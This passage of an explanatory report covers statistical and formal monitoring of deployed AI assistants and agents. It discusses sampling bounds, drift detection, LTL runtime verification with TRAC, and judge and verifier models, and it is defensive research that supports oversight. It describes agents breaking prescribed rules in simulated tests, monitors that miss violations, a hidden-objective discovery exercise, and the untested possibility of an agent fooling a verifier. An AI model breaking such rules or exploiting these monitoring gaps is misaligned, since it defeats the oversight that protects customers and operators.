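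The same reasoning applies to the check on the affordability monitor. Staff examine 200 applications a quarter and accept up to four misread incomes. Four errors is a rate of 2% in the sample, but the true rate could be as high as 4.5%.

These figures assume that the violation rate stays constant over the period, that the bank fixes the sample size in advance instead of stopping when the results look good, and that reviewers, whether people or judge models, catch every violation. If they catch only 80%, the bank needs 37,500 clean conversations instead of 30,000. The arithmetic also applies to each context separately. If 1% of customers write in Welsh, a sample of 30,000 contains about 300 Welsh conversations, which support a limit of only 1 in 100 for those customers.

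Targeted sampling finds more violations than random sampling for the same effort. Suppose there are 50 disclosures among 100,000 conversations in a month. A simple filter picks out 2,000 conversations that mention an account number the customer did not supply, and these contain 40 of the 50. Reading 1,000 random conversations a month would turn up about one disclosure every two months, while reading 1,000 of the filtered ones would turn up about 20 each month, enough for engineers to see what is going wrong. But the rate in the filtered sample, 2%, is 40 times the true rate, and reviewers who read only filtered conversations will miss the other ten disclosures.

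The bank can correct the estimate by also sampling the unfiltered conversations and weighting each disclosure by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers read half of the 2,000, each disclosure found there counts as two. If they also read 1,000 of the remaining 98,000, each disclosure found there counts as 98. The weighted total is right on average but unstable. Nine times out of ten, the second sample contains no disclosures and the estimate is about 40. Otherwise, the estimate usually jumps to about 138. Even when the second sample contains no disclosures, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 294 among the 98,000. Targeted sampling is good for finding faults, but the bank still needs a large random sample to show that the assistant meets its limit.

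### Systems the monitor sees only in part

An outside organisation's monitor will rarely see everything that affects a decision. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extends fairness monitoring to this situation. It models a bank and its applicants as a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. The monitor sees each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score or other hidden features.

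The paper illustrates the difficulty with two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, heads and tails are equally likely overall. If they pick one at the start and keep it, an observer who can't see which coin it is will record 90% heads or 90% tails forever and learn nothing about the other coin.

To exclude such cases, the paper assumes that the process can get from any state to any other, does not move in a fixed cycle, and has run long enough for its overall proportions to settle. Someone must also know an upper limit on the process's mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering.

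Under these assumptions the monitor can give a guaranteed range for a fairness measure, but the range narrows very slowly. One such measure is the chance that the next applicant belongs to the first group and gets a loan, minus the same chance for the second group. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the monitor needed about 4 billion observations to get within 0.1 of this difference with 95% confidence. It needed about a trillion for demographic parity, which involves division and so magnifies the error. A formula in the 2025 paper by Henzinger and colleagues implies that about 740 applicants from each group would be enough if the monitor saw the full state.

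Most of this difference comes from the mixing time, for which the researchers had only a very cautious limit of about 170,590 steps. After about 700 million steps, the monitor's best estimate had nearly settled, but its guaranteed range still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. In a second, artificial example, they knew a tighter limit, 7.45 steps instead of 204.94, which cuts the observations needed by a factor of about 27. No bank gets a trillion applicants, so an outside monitor would do better to ask for the hidden features than to wait for more decisions.

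*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) shows that a monitor that observes every outcome can calculate the rate of past outcomes exactly, storing only one number and assuming nothing about the system. But without assumptions, no monitor can guarantee anything about the long-run rate, because a bank that has refused everyone so far might approve everyone from tomorrow.

### Monitoring without outcomes

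Several research groups have tried to detect a failing system before the true outcomes arrive. They look for *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, the system or the relation between them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, divides the methods for finding changes in that relation into two kinds. Methods based on error rates detect a loss of performance directly but need labels. Methods that compare data distributions work without labels, but the changes they find may be harmless. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply chain models in which every drift test gave a highly statistically significant result, but none of the results had any practical meaning.

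Solozobov's experiment used 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through Lending Club, a US lending company. It tracked four quantities that need no repayment data: the applicants' features, the model's scores, its uncertainty and its confidence. When Solozobov artificially changed the applicants' features, a common index of how far a distribution has moved rose by up to 1.84 for the features and 0.92 for the scores. Many companies treat 0.2 on this index as a warning. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and repayment, none of the four quantities changed in any period.

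That second result also follows from logic. In a recession, people may default more often even though their incomes and forms are the same as before. The model then receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, so nothing computed from them can change. Ordinary changes over the 11 years also pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum in later periods. It could then no longer separate mild problems from serious ones, although the individual measurements still could.

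*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective monitor, D3M. It uses a model whose last layer represents many plausible versions of itself. Before launch, D3M takes batches of familiar data, compares each version's answers with the main model's, and records the highest rate of disagreement in each batch. After launch, it does the same with new data and raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values. With that threshold, about 5% of batches will trigger false alarms if nothing has changed.

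Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease data, two sets of images, and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report few false alarms when a change was harmless, and detection rates competitive with earlier methods when it was harmful. Their proof that D3M catches harmful changes depends on assumptions about the change and about the true labels. Solozobov points out that disagreement can fail as a signal because all the versions may go wrong in the same way. In the recession example, they would all agree that the applicants will repay.

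Tan, Shih and Yang, who work at American Express, adapted statistical process control, a family of methods for detecting when a process leaves its normal range, in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). With limited computing power, their detector caught more drift than earlier methods, but the evidence comes from simulations. Mougan Navarro's thesis instead compares explanations, which show how much each input contributed to each prediction, and finds this more sensitive than comparing the data themselves. The thesis also uses explanations to test fairness. A second program tries to guess a person's group from the explanations, and if it does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. This test needs no repayment data, but it does need group membership and enough access to the model to compute explanations.

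Any of these methods can give the bank a reason to look more closely, but a test about repayment still needs repayment records. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine, where testing whether the relation between patients' data and their outcomes has changed still requires new labels, which are slow and expensive to collect.

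### Privacy and outside access

A monitor usually has to collect more data about people to get better evidence. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory that tracks its workers and warns them when they enter an area with autonomous robots. Workers want to be able to withdraw their consent to tracking. Managers want to hold employees accountable for accidents, which gives the same location data a second use. The example puts safety first by requiring the system to always warn workers, so nobody can opt out of tracking. The paper leaves a method for ranking such values to future work.

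Keeping less data reduces the conflict. The monitor that Henzinger and colleagues built for fully observed systems checks demographic parity with 15 stored numbers, so the bank could delete each applicant's group after counting it. But an auditor could then no longer check the bank's count. Rao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between privacy and detail in tools that summarise users' conversations. Removing names may not protect people's privacy, because the times and details in an incident report can reveal who was involved.

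Privacy also limits what outsiders can see. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. The NIST report lists these obstacles among the problems common to all monitoring, which it sorts into five groups.

| Group | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|
| Methods and tools | No trusted guidelines; measures that suit only one use; variable results; risks to privacy and security |
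| Visibility | Little direct view of models and their data; little sharing of information about incidents |
| Pace of change | Frequent new releases; too few human reviewers for rapid roll-outs |
| Incentives and culture | Competitive pressure; little reward for openness; paperwork |
| Resources | The cost of computing and staff; a shortage of experts |

Companies' incentives make outside access especially difficult, since much of the relevant information is proprietary and disclosing it can expose them to legal action. Workshop participants asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance, and observed that third-party evaluations are often done only once. Access can determine what an evaluator finds. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

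An outside monitor might run its own program on the bank's servers and take away only the totals. It would still depend on the bank to supply every application. To check this, the monitor could submit fictitious applications without telling the bank which ones they are, and see whether the count includes them all.

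## Checking rules about sequences of actions

Even a monitor with complete records will miss some violations if it examines each action on its own. Suppose an online shop's AI assistant ships a parcel at 10:02 and the shop confirms the customer's payment at 10:05. The shop wants both events, but it should confirm payment before the parcel ships. Alamdari and colleagues list several requirements of this type. For example, an assistant should greet the customer and give its identification number before continuing the conversation, and it should not process a transaction above $10,000 until a person has authorised it. The rule about eventually paying every valid invoice also concerns order, but it sets no deadline.

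AI agents often make tool calls in the wrong order. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on twelve kinds of task with a prescribed procedure. It scored six aspects of each run, such as whether the agent took the right branch and whether it called each tool the right number of times. Every model had its lowest pass rate on the overall order of the calls.

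### Linear temporal logic

Researchers in runtime verification usually write rules about the order of actions in a formal language, so that one general program can check them all. Programmers could instead write separate code for each rule, but then someone would have to check each program for mistakes. One widely used formal language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

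An LTL formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as *paid* or *ship*. It combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and uses four operators to relate one step to others.

| Operator | Written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Next | ○*p* | *p* is true at the next step |
| Until | *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step before that |
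| Eventually | ◇*p* | *p* is true now or at some later step |
| Always | □*p* | *p* is true now and at every later step |

"Eventually *p*" (◇*p*) is short for True U *p*, and "always *p*" (□*p*) is short for ¬◇¬*p*, since *p* always holds if it never fails.

The shipping rule could be ¬*ship* U *paid*. This is slightly stricter than the shop intended, because "until" requires the payment to happen at some point. If a customer abandons her order, the formula is false even though the shop has done nothing wrong. The formula (¬*ship* U *paid*) ∨ □¬*ship* also covers this case, because it lets the assistant either ship nothing before payment or ship nothing at all.

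LTL describes infinite sequences, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore base the verdict on every way the record could continue. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation can satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. If the assistant ships before payment, it has violated the shipping rule. If payment comes first, the rule is satisfied whatever happens later. Until one or the other happens, the verdict is "undecided". Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead people, because they need to know whether a rule is settled or a violation may still occur. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls judgements like "violated" and "satisfied" irrevocable, because they hold for every extension of the record.

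### How TRAC works

Alamdari and colleagues call their monitor TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It goes through the same cycle after every output of the system:

1. The labelling function reads the history so far and returns the facts that are true at this step.
2. TRAC rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the record must satisfy, given those facts.
3. If the formula has changed, TRAC saves the step number, input, output, facts and new formula as evidence. The paper calls this record a witness.
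4. If the formula has shrunk to False, TRAC reports "violated". If it has shrunk to True, TRAC reports "satisfied". Otherwise it reports "undecided".

The technical name for the rewriting is progression. Let σ be the set of facts that are true now, and let prg(φ, σ) be the rewritten version of a formula φ. Each simple fact becomes True or False, and the operators follow these rules:

prg(○φ, σ) = φ

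prg(◇φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∨ ◇φ

prg(□φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∧ □φ

prg(φ U ψ, σ) = prg(ψ, σ) ∨ (prg(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The rule for □, for example, splits "always φ" into φ now and "always φ" from the next step on.

Under one privacy rule for the bank's chat assistant, whenever a customer withdraws consent to the use of a document (*w*), the assistant must eventually delete it (*d*). The formula is *R* = □(*w* → ◇*d*), and the table applies it step by step to a short conversation.

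| Step | Event | True facts | What remains to be satisfied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer uploads a payslip | none | *R* | Undecided |
| 2 | She withdraws her consent | *w* | ◇*d* ∧ *R* | Undecided |
| 3 | She asks about interest rates | none | ◇*d* ∧ *R* | Undecided |
| 4 | The assistant deletes the payslip | *d* | *R* | Undecided |
| 5 | She says goodbye | none | *R* | Undecided |

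At step 2, *w* is true and *d* is false, so *w* → ◇*d* becomes False ∨ (False ∨ ◇*d*), which simplifies to ◇*d*. The □ keeps the rule itself in force, so the formula becomes ◇*d* ∧ *R*, which means the assistant must delete this payslip at some point and keep following the rule. The deletion at step 4 turns ◇*d* into True, which leaves only *R*. Since the formula changed only at steps 2 and 4, the witness contains only the withdrawal and the deletion.

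Many monitors instead compile the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. Bauer and colleagues show how to build the smallest such machine, which also reports each definite verdict at the earliest possible step. Progression keeps the rules in readable form, so staff can see which rule the system has broken and what it still has to do. They can also add or remove a rule without rebuilding the monitor. Another version of TRAC uses the remaining formula to help prevent violations.

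### "Eventually" and deadlines

All five verdicts in the table are "undecided", and they would stay that way however long the conversation lasted. The monitor can never report a violation, because the assistant might still delete the payslip at the next step. It can't report "satisfied" either, because the customer might upload another document and withdraw her consent again. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) calls properties like *R* non-monitorable, because no finite observation can lead to a conclusive verdict.

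The remaining formula is more useful here than the verdict. It includes ◇*d* at step 3, which means a deletion is outstanding, but no longer includes it at step 5. The bank could have staff check any deletion that has been outstanding for a week.

A deadline makes violations detectable. Suppose the assistant must delete the document no later than the step after the withdrawal:

*D* = □(*w* → (*d* ∨ ○*d*))

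After step 2, the remaining formula is *d* ∧ *D*, so the deletion has to happen at step 3. At that step the customer asks about interest rates and the assistant deletes nothing, so the formula becomes False and the monitor reports a violation. The deletion at step 4 cannot undo the violation. One rule in the TRAC experiments sets a similar but longer deadline. A cooking agent may take a knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps.

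| Rule | Can a monitor report "satisfied"? | Can it report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete this payslip eventually | Yes | No |
| Never reveal another customer's data | No | Yes |
| Ship nothing before payment | Yes | Yes |
| Delete eventually after every withdrawal | No | No |
| Delete by the next step after every withdrawal | No | Yes |

For a rule that something must never happen, "undecided" is therefore the best result an honest monitor can give while the system is running.

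If the customer withdraws her consent and closes the chat, a monitor that counts steps never reaches the deadline, because no further steps arrive. For a limit such as 30 days, the bank has to record the time of each event and run the check on a schedule. Bauer and colleagues extend the three verdicts to a timed version of LTL that can express such limits.

If a task has a clear end, that can serve as the deadline. Elkoussy and Perez check "eventually" rules only after the run ends, because the agent could still comply until then. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools, supports obligations that the agent must meet before it declares its task done. The wording of the shipping rule matters more in these cases. If the shop closes the record of an abandoned order, the order violates ¬*ship* U *paid* but not the longer formula.

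### What the guarantee covers

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it never reports a false fact or omits a relevant one. For any LTL formula and any finite history, a result of "violated" then means that no extension of the history can satisfy the formula, and "satisfied" means that no extension can violate it.

TRAC can still miss a definite verdict. Suppose one department requires the assistant to delete a payslip eventually and another forbids it from ever deleting one. The combined formula is ◇*d* ∧ □¬*d*, which no sequence of actions can satisfy, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But as long as the assistant deletes no payslip, progression returns the same formula and TRAC reports "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cases are rare in real specifications. An organisation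 whose departments write rules separately could check them for contradictions before launch.

The assumption of perfect labels is a bigger practical problem. If a labelling function is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting 50 labels in a row right. Many errors will not affect a verdict, but one that does can make every later verdict wrong too. If the function labels a question about consent as a withdrawal, the assistant will have no reason to delete anything, *D* will become False one step later, and TRAC will report a violation for the rest of the conversation.

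A variant called TRAC with Reset restarts the rule after each definite verdict so that it can count repeated violations. Restarting also discards unfinished obligations. Suppose the customer withdraws consent to one document at step 2 and another at step 3, and the assistant deletes neither. The violation at step 3 resets the rule, so the monitor no longer checks for the second deletion, due at step 4, and reports one violation instead of two.

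Plain LTL also cannot distinguish one document from another. Under *R*, two withdrawals leave the same ◇*d* as one, so a single deletion satisfies the requirement for both. Similarly, paying one invoice would discharge the duty to pay all the others. The bank can define separate facts for each document or use first-order temporal logic, whose variables range over documents, customers or files. Elkoussy and Perez use a fragment of this logic to express rules such as "an agent must eventually write back every file it reads". Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, apply this kind of logic to privacy rules.

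### Judge models compared with TRAC

A company could avoid formal logic by giving the log and the rules to a judge model, a language model that decides whether behaviour meets a stated criterion. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC in three simulated environments. The agents were several language models that were given the rules but sometimes broke them. In Trucks, the agents had to deliver 20 packages with one truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, the agents prepared a meal under four rules, including the one about the knife. In ScienceWorld, the agents used a thermometer under five rules, such as measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

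The researchers then tested different ways to find the violations in the same logs. Some judge models received only the log and the rules. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and some of these were also given a perfect list of which facts were true at each step. In the TRAC condition, a language model only labelled the facts, and TRAC with Reset did the reasoning about time.

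The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the method reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if there are 60 real violations and a judge reports 40, of which 30 are real, the judge's precision is 75%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.6.

Across 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. Small labelling models combined with TRAC did better than the largest models judging alone, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much more expensive to run. Giving the judges completely accurate facts did not reliably improve their scores. Since they no longer had to recognise the events themselves, this suggests that their main difficulty was working out how events at different times related to the rules.

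The table shows how often each model labelled facts correctly.

| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In Trucks, every model mislabelled more than a fifth of the facts, and the largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. A bank with similar results would gain little from paying for a larger labelling model. It might do better to read the facts directly from its database where it can.

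The comparison favours TRAC in one way, because the researchers determined the right answers by running TRAC with Reset on perfect labels. Several Trucks rules allow an agent to load a package at most once. If the agent loads it three times, the second loading is a violation, but the reset then erases the record of the earlier loadings and the third one passes. The researchers told the judges to treat every action as done even if it broke a rule, so a judge that followed this instruction would flag the third loading and be marked wrong. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the judges also did badly in simpler tests that did not depend on the reset.

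### Longer gaps and more rules

For these tests, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs in which each step described random objects, such as a red oval next to a deer. Judges could not guess what came next from knowledge of the world, as they might with an invoice and a payment. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple rule required an event *A* and, at some later step, an event *B*:

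◇(*A* ∧ ○◇*B*)

The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible paths, each a series of events in a fixed order.

The tests varied the gap between events from 1 step to 1,000. With the simple rule, the smaller models began to get worse at a gap of about 10 steps and fell to near-chance accuracy, while the frontier models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the frontier models also got worse as the gap grew, and the smaller ones fell to chance. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) similarly finds that accuracy on formal-language tasks falls sharply as the input gets longer.

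Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20 had a similar effect. Smaller models lost accuracy even with simple rules, and frontier models lost accuracy with complex ones. The result for complex rules is harder to interpret because the gap between events changed too, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty. More facts per step also made the task harder. Describing seven kinds of rule in informal English, in precise English, or in precise English with the LTL formula did not reliably help.

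The seven models named in the paper's experiments (the six in the table above and GPT-4o mini) all date from 2024 or 2025. Later studies of somewhat newer judges still find problems with long records. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed well with human reviewers on three checks of coding agents, but struggled to check whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

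Two other studies give less direct evidence about checking order. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed program checks had caught, and it missed the same 12 after researchers gave it the full audit logs. Those checks compared the details of tool calls, so the judge failed at applying exact rules generally, rather than rules about order in particular. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge on a deployed food-ordering agent. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed, and it missed some breaches of a required confirmation step. Its instructions partly explain these misses, because they had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation.

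The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may do much better. Alamdari and colleagues also did not let the judges use tools. With tools, a current model could write a short program to check the order of events, so a program would again do the part that the judges found hard. They suggest studying such generated monitors in future work.

### Mistakes in the rules

A correct program can still apply a bad rule. Alamdari and colleagues converted the Trucks rules automatically from an existing planning language but translated the others into LTL by hand. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes this kind of translation as labour-intensive and error-prone, and suggests that language models could help. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that the models' success rate falls as the formulas become more complex.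 The bank could test a draft formula on a few short conversations with known answers, including one in which the customer leaves halfway through.

Rules can also be too narrow or too strict. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a program that checked agents' records against eight fixed rules. It caught every fault of four types but none of two other types. The researchers later wrote a rule that required a particular sequence of actions. This rule caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original program had passed. Actions can often be taken in more than one acceptable order, so a rule should prescribe only the parts of the order that matter.

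Missing records also cause false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked existing logs of AI agents against rules requiring approval before risky actions. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so the monitor in effect reported any risky action. It raised an alarm on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

Some requirements cannot be expressed in LTL. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window requires arithmetic, which LTL lacks. Other requirements can be expressed only in part. A formula can check that the bank's assistant greets the customer before asking for her account number, but if the bank also wants the greeting to be warm, the labelling function has to include a criterion for warmth.

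## Judging conduct against rules in ordinary language

Many value-based tests require judgement, such as whether a greeting was warm. A bank may want its chat assistant to treat customers respectfully, disclose that it cannot give legal advice, and avoid promising a loan that no loan officer has approved. No database field records whether a reply contained a promise, so a labelling function has to determine this from the text.

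### Classifiers, judge models and verifiers

The cheapest labelling function to run is a classifier with fixed categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers collect thousands of examples, label them as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a model to separate them. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the examples. It runs quickly, but developers have to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

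Guard models usually check for general harms such as violence or hate speech, which leaves out most of what a particular company cares about. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer a refund policy that did not exist. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) point out in *DynaGuard* that such a promise is far outside the categories of guard models like Meta's Llama Guard. They built DynaBench, a set of 543 test conversations in which an assistant has to follow a company's own rules. Llama Guard 3 accepts custom categories, but its F1 score on DynaBench was only 13.1%. About half of the conversations contain a violation, so a program that flagged every conversation would have scored about 66%.

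A judge model receives the criterion in words together with the conversation, so the bank can change a test by editing a sentence. OpenAI's judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, also writes out its reasoning for a reviewer to read, although that reasoning can contain invented policy language. The weakness of this method is the computing power it needs. In some product launches, an internal judge of this type used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. OpenAI reduces this load by having small classifiers pick out the relevant content first. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a judge model.

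Costs grow with the number of criteria, because the judge needs a separate request for each one or has to write a longer answer. Bundling criteria also makes mistakes more likely. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which judges applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on all of them. The two public judges scored 46% and 44%, and OpenAI's internal judge scored 52%. This is a strict measure, because small error rates on each policy add up.

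Multi-criterion verifiers are meant to be as flexible as a judge while using closer to the resources of a classifier. They accept many criteria in ordinary language and return a separate verdict on each. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) present one called the Verifier Foundation Model (VFM). They suggest that it could also label events for TRAC, which would then check their order. The VFM's weaknesses are that someone must first rewrite the rules as questions and that it needs further training for each use.

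### Splitting a rule into questions

Each question given to the VFM should be atomic, meaning it covers one property, and a human auditor should be able to answer it from the record alone. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" meets both requirements, but "Does this response comply with all relevant SEC regulations?" is not atomic because it covers many duties under US securities law.

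Suppose the bank's rule is "Never promise a loan, and refer anyone who asks about eligibility to a loan officer." It could become three questions:

1. Did the assistant avoid promising a loan?
2. Did the customer ask about eligibility?
3. If so, did the assistant refer the customer to a loan officer?

The questions add up quickly. Pitis and colleagues got six questions from a passage of about 115 words in the instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They also used a language model to estimate how many legal provisions applied to MyCity, New York City's chatbot for small businesses, and got roughly 2,100. Most of these would be irrelevant to any one conversation.

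Splitting each rule into separate questions improved the VFM's results. On DynaBench, an early version had an F1 of 85.0% with one question for each part of a rule, but 72.7% with one question per rule. Some of the difference arises because more questions give more chances to catch a violation. Splitting made a larger general-purpose judge, Gemma 4 26B, less accurate. Its F1 fell from 92.2% with the original rules to 80.7% with the split questions, because it became less likely to report any failure. Changing a bank's labelling function may therefore require rewriting its criteria.

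A verdict covers only the question that was asked, so translating a rule into a question poorly can lose part of the rule. If the bank asked "Did the assistant say that the loan was approved?", a reply such as "You won't have any trouble getting this one" would pass, even though it implies approval. Pitis and colleagues leave a general method for checking translations to future work.

### Reading the conversation once

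The VFM processes the conversation once and stores the result, whereas a simple judge would process the whole conversation again for every question. Each question then branches off from the stored result, and a final layer turns the end of each branch into three probabilities, for yes, no and not applicable. When a criterion is positively worded, yes means it is satisfied and no means it is violated. The branches have no access to one another, so adding a question cannot change the verdict on the others.

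On one H100, a common data-centre chip, the version with 4 billion parameters checked 1,000 criteria against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in 1.81 seconds. A judge of the same size that gave one-word answers would have taken an estimated 6.8 seconds on the same software. On server software that automatically reuses shared text, the two types of model took the same time. Most of the speedup therefore comes from processing the conversation once for all the criteria, which an ordinary judge can also do if it doesn't have to write out its reasoning.

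"Not applicable" combines two situations that the bank should treat differently. The customer may never have asked about eligibility, in which case there was nothing to refer. Or part of the transcript may be missing, so nobody can tell whether she asked, and the verdict should be "undecided". Asking about the precondition separately, as in question 2 above, helps tell the two situations apart.

### How accurate the verifier is

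Pitis and colleagues trained the VFM on CriteriaBank, a collection of about 394,000 examples with 321,000 different criteria. Most of the examples come from real chatbot conversations, for which a language model wrote suitable questions. Two other models labelled every example, and a third model settled disagreements.

Three of the researchers audited 75 examples without seeing the labels. On the 69 they could score, the final labels agreed with the human majority 88.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the labels from the model that wrote the questions. In the audit, the researchers also confirmed nine errors in the original labels, and a verifier trained on those labels repeated all nine.

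The table compares the 4-billion-parameter VFM, after further training for each task, with other models.

| Test | VFM | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial conversations under three regulations (accuracy) | 88.8% | GPT-5.4: 83.9% |
| Artificial conversations about healthcare and payments, two fields absent from training (accuracy) | 77.7% | GPT-5.4: 75.5% |
| DynaBench (F1) | 88.5% | DynaGuard-8B: 73.1%; Gemma 4 26B: 92.2% |

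The comparison with GPT-5.4 is somewhat unfair because the VFM could learn from the training labels when each regulation applied, whereas GPT-5.4 received only the questions. CriteriaBank made little difference on the first test, where a model of the same size without it scored 88.2%. It helped mainly when there were few examples of the task itself.

On DynaBench, the best result came from combining models. The VFM ranked the rules by how likely the assistant was to have broken them, and Gemma then judged only the top three, which always included the broken rule. This raised F1 to 94.6%.

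The test most relevant to a company used 50 real phone calls in which an assistant checked patients' insurance benefits. The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models got between 83% and 87% of the verdicts right. GPT-5.4 scored 74.6% when it received one question at a time and 83.9% when it filled in a single form for the whole call. But accuracy is misleading here, because the correct verdict was a violation less than a fifth of the time. Even the best verifier approved about 20% of the true violations.

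The VFM was also usually confident when it made these errors, which makes them hard to find. Thirty-seven of the 50 calls contained at least one violation, and the VFM flagged something in 84.7% of them. Sending the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts to a reviewer raised this only to 87.4%. On DynaBench, by contrast, sending the least certain quarter of the conversations to Gemma was enough to match Gemma's own score. A bank that tested its escalation rule only on artificial conversations could easily have trusted it too much.

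Pitis and colleagues conclude that such verifiers are best for "monitoring and escalation rather than standalone enforcement". That seems right for the insurance calls, where automatic approval would have let a fifth of the violations through. They have not tested whether an agent could learn to fool the verifier, and they ran all their tests in English.

### When violations are rare

Violations were common in the insurance calls, but they are rare in a well-run service, where most of the flags from even an accurate judge are false alarms. Two numbers describe the judge's errors. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of violations that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of compliant conversations that it does not flag.

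Suppose the bank's assistant has 100,000 conversations in a month and makes an improper promise in 100 of them. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Promise | No promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| No alarm | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, or 7.4%, are correct. The judge wrongly flags only 1% of compliant conversations, but these outnumber violations 999 to 1. If 10,000 conversations contained a promise, about 90% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

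Some real problems are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and warns that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms from the judge in the example would be correct.

Testing many criteria adds more false alarms. If each of 50 criteria has a 1% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, about 39% of compliant conversations will trigger at least one alarm. The judge is still useful for finding violations. At three minutes per conversation, staff could read the 1,079 flagged conversations in 54 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 5,000.

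### Recovering the true rate

The bank would be wrong to report that 1.079% of conversations contained a promise, since the true figure is 0.1%. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let θ be the true violation rate, *p* the share of conversations with an alarm, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Alarms come from violations that the judge catches and from compliant conversations that it gets wrong:

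*p* = θ × *Se* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

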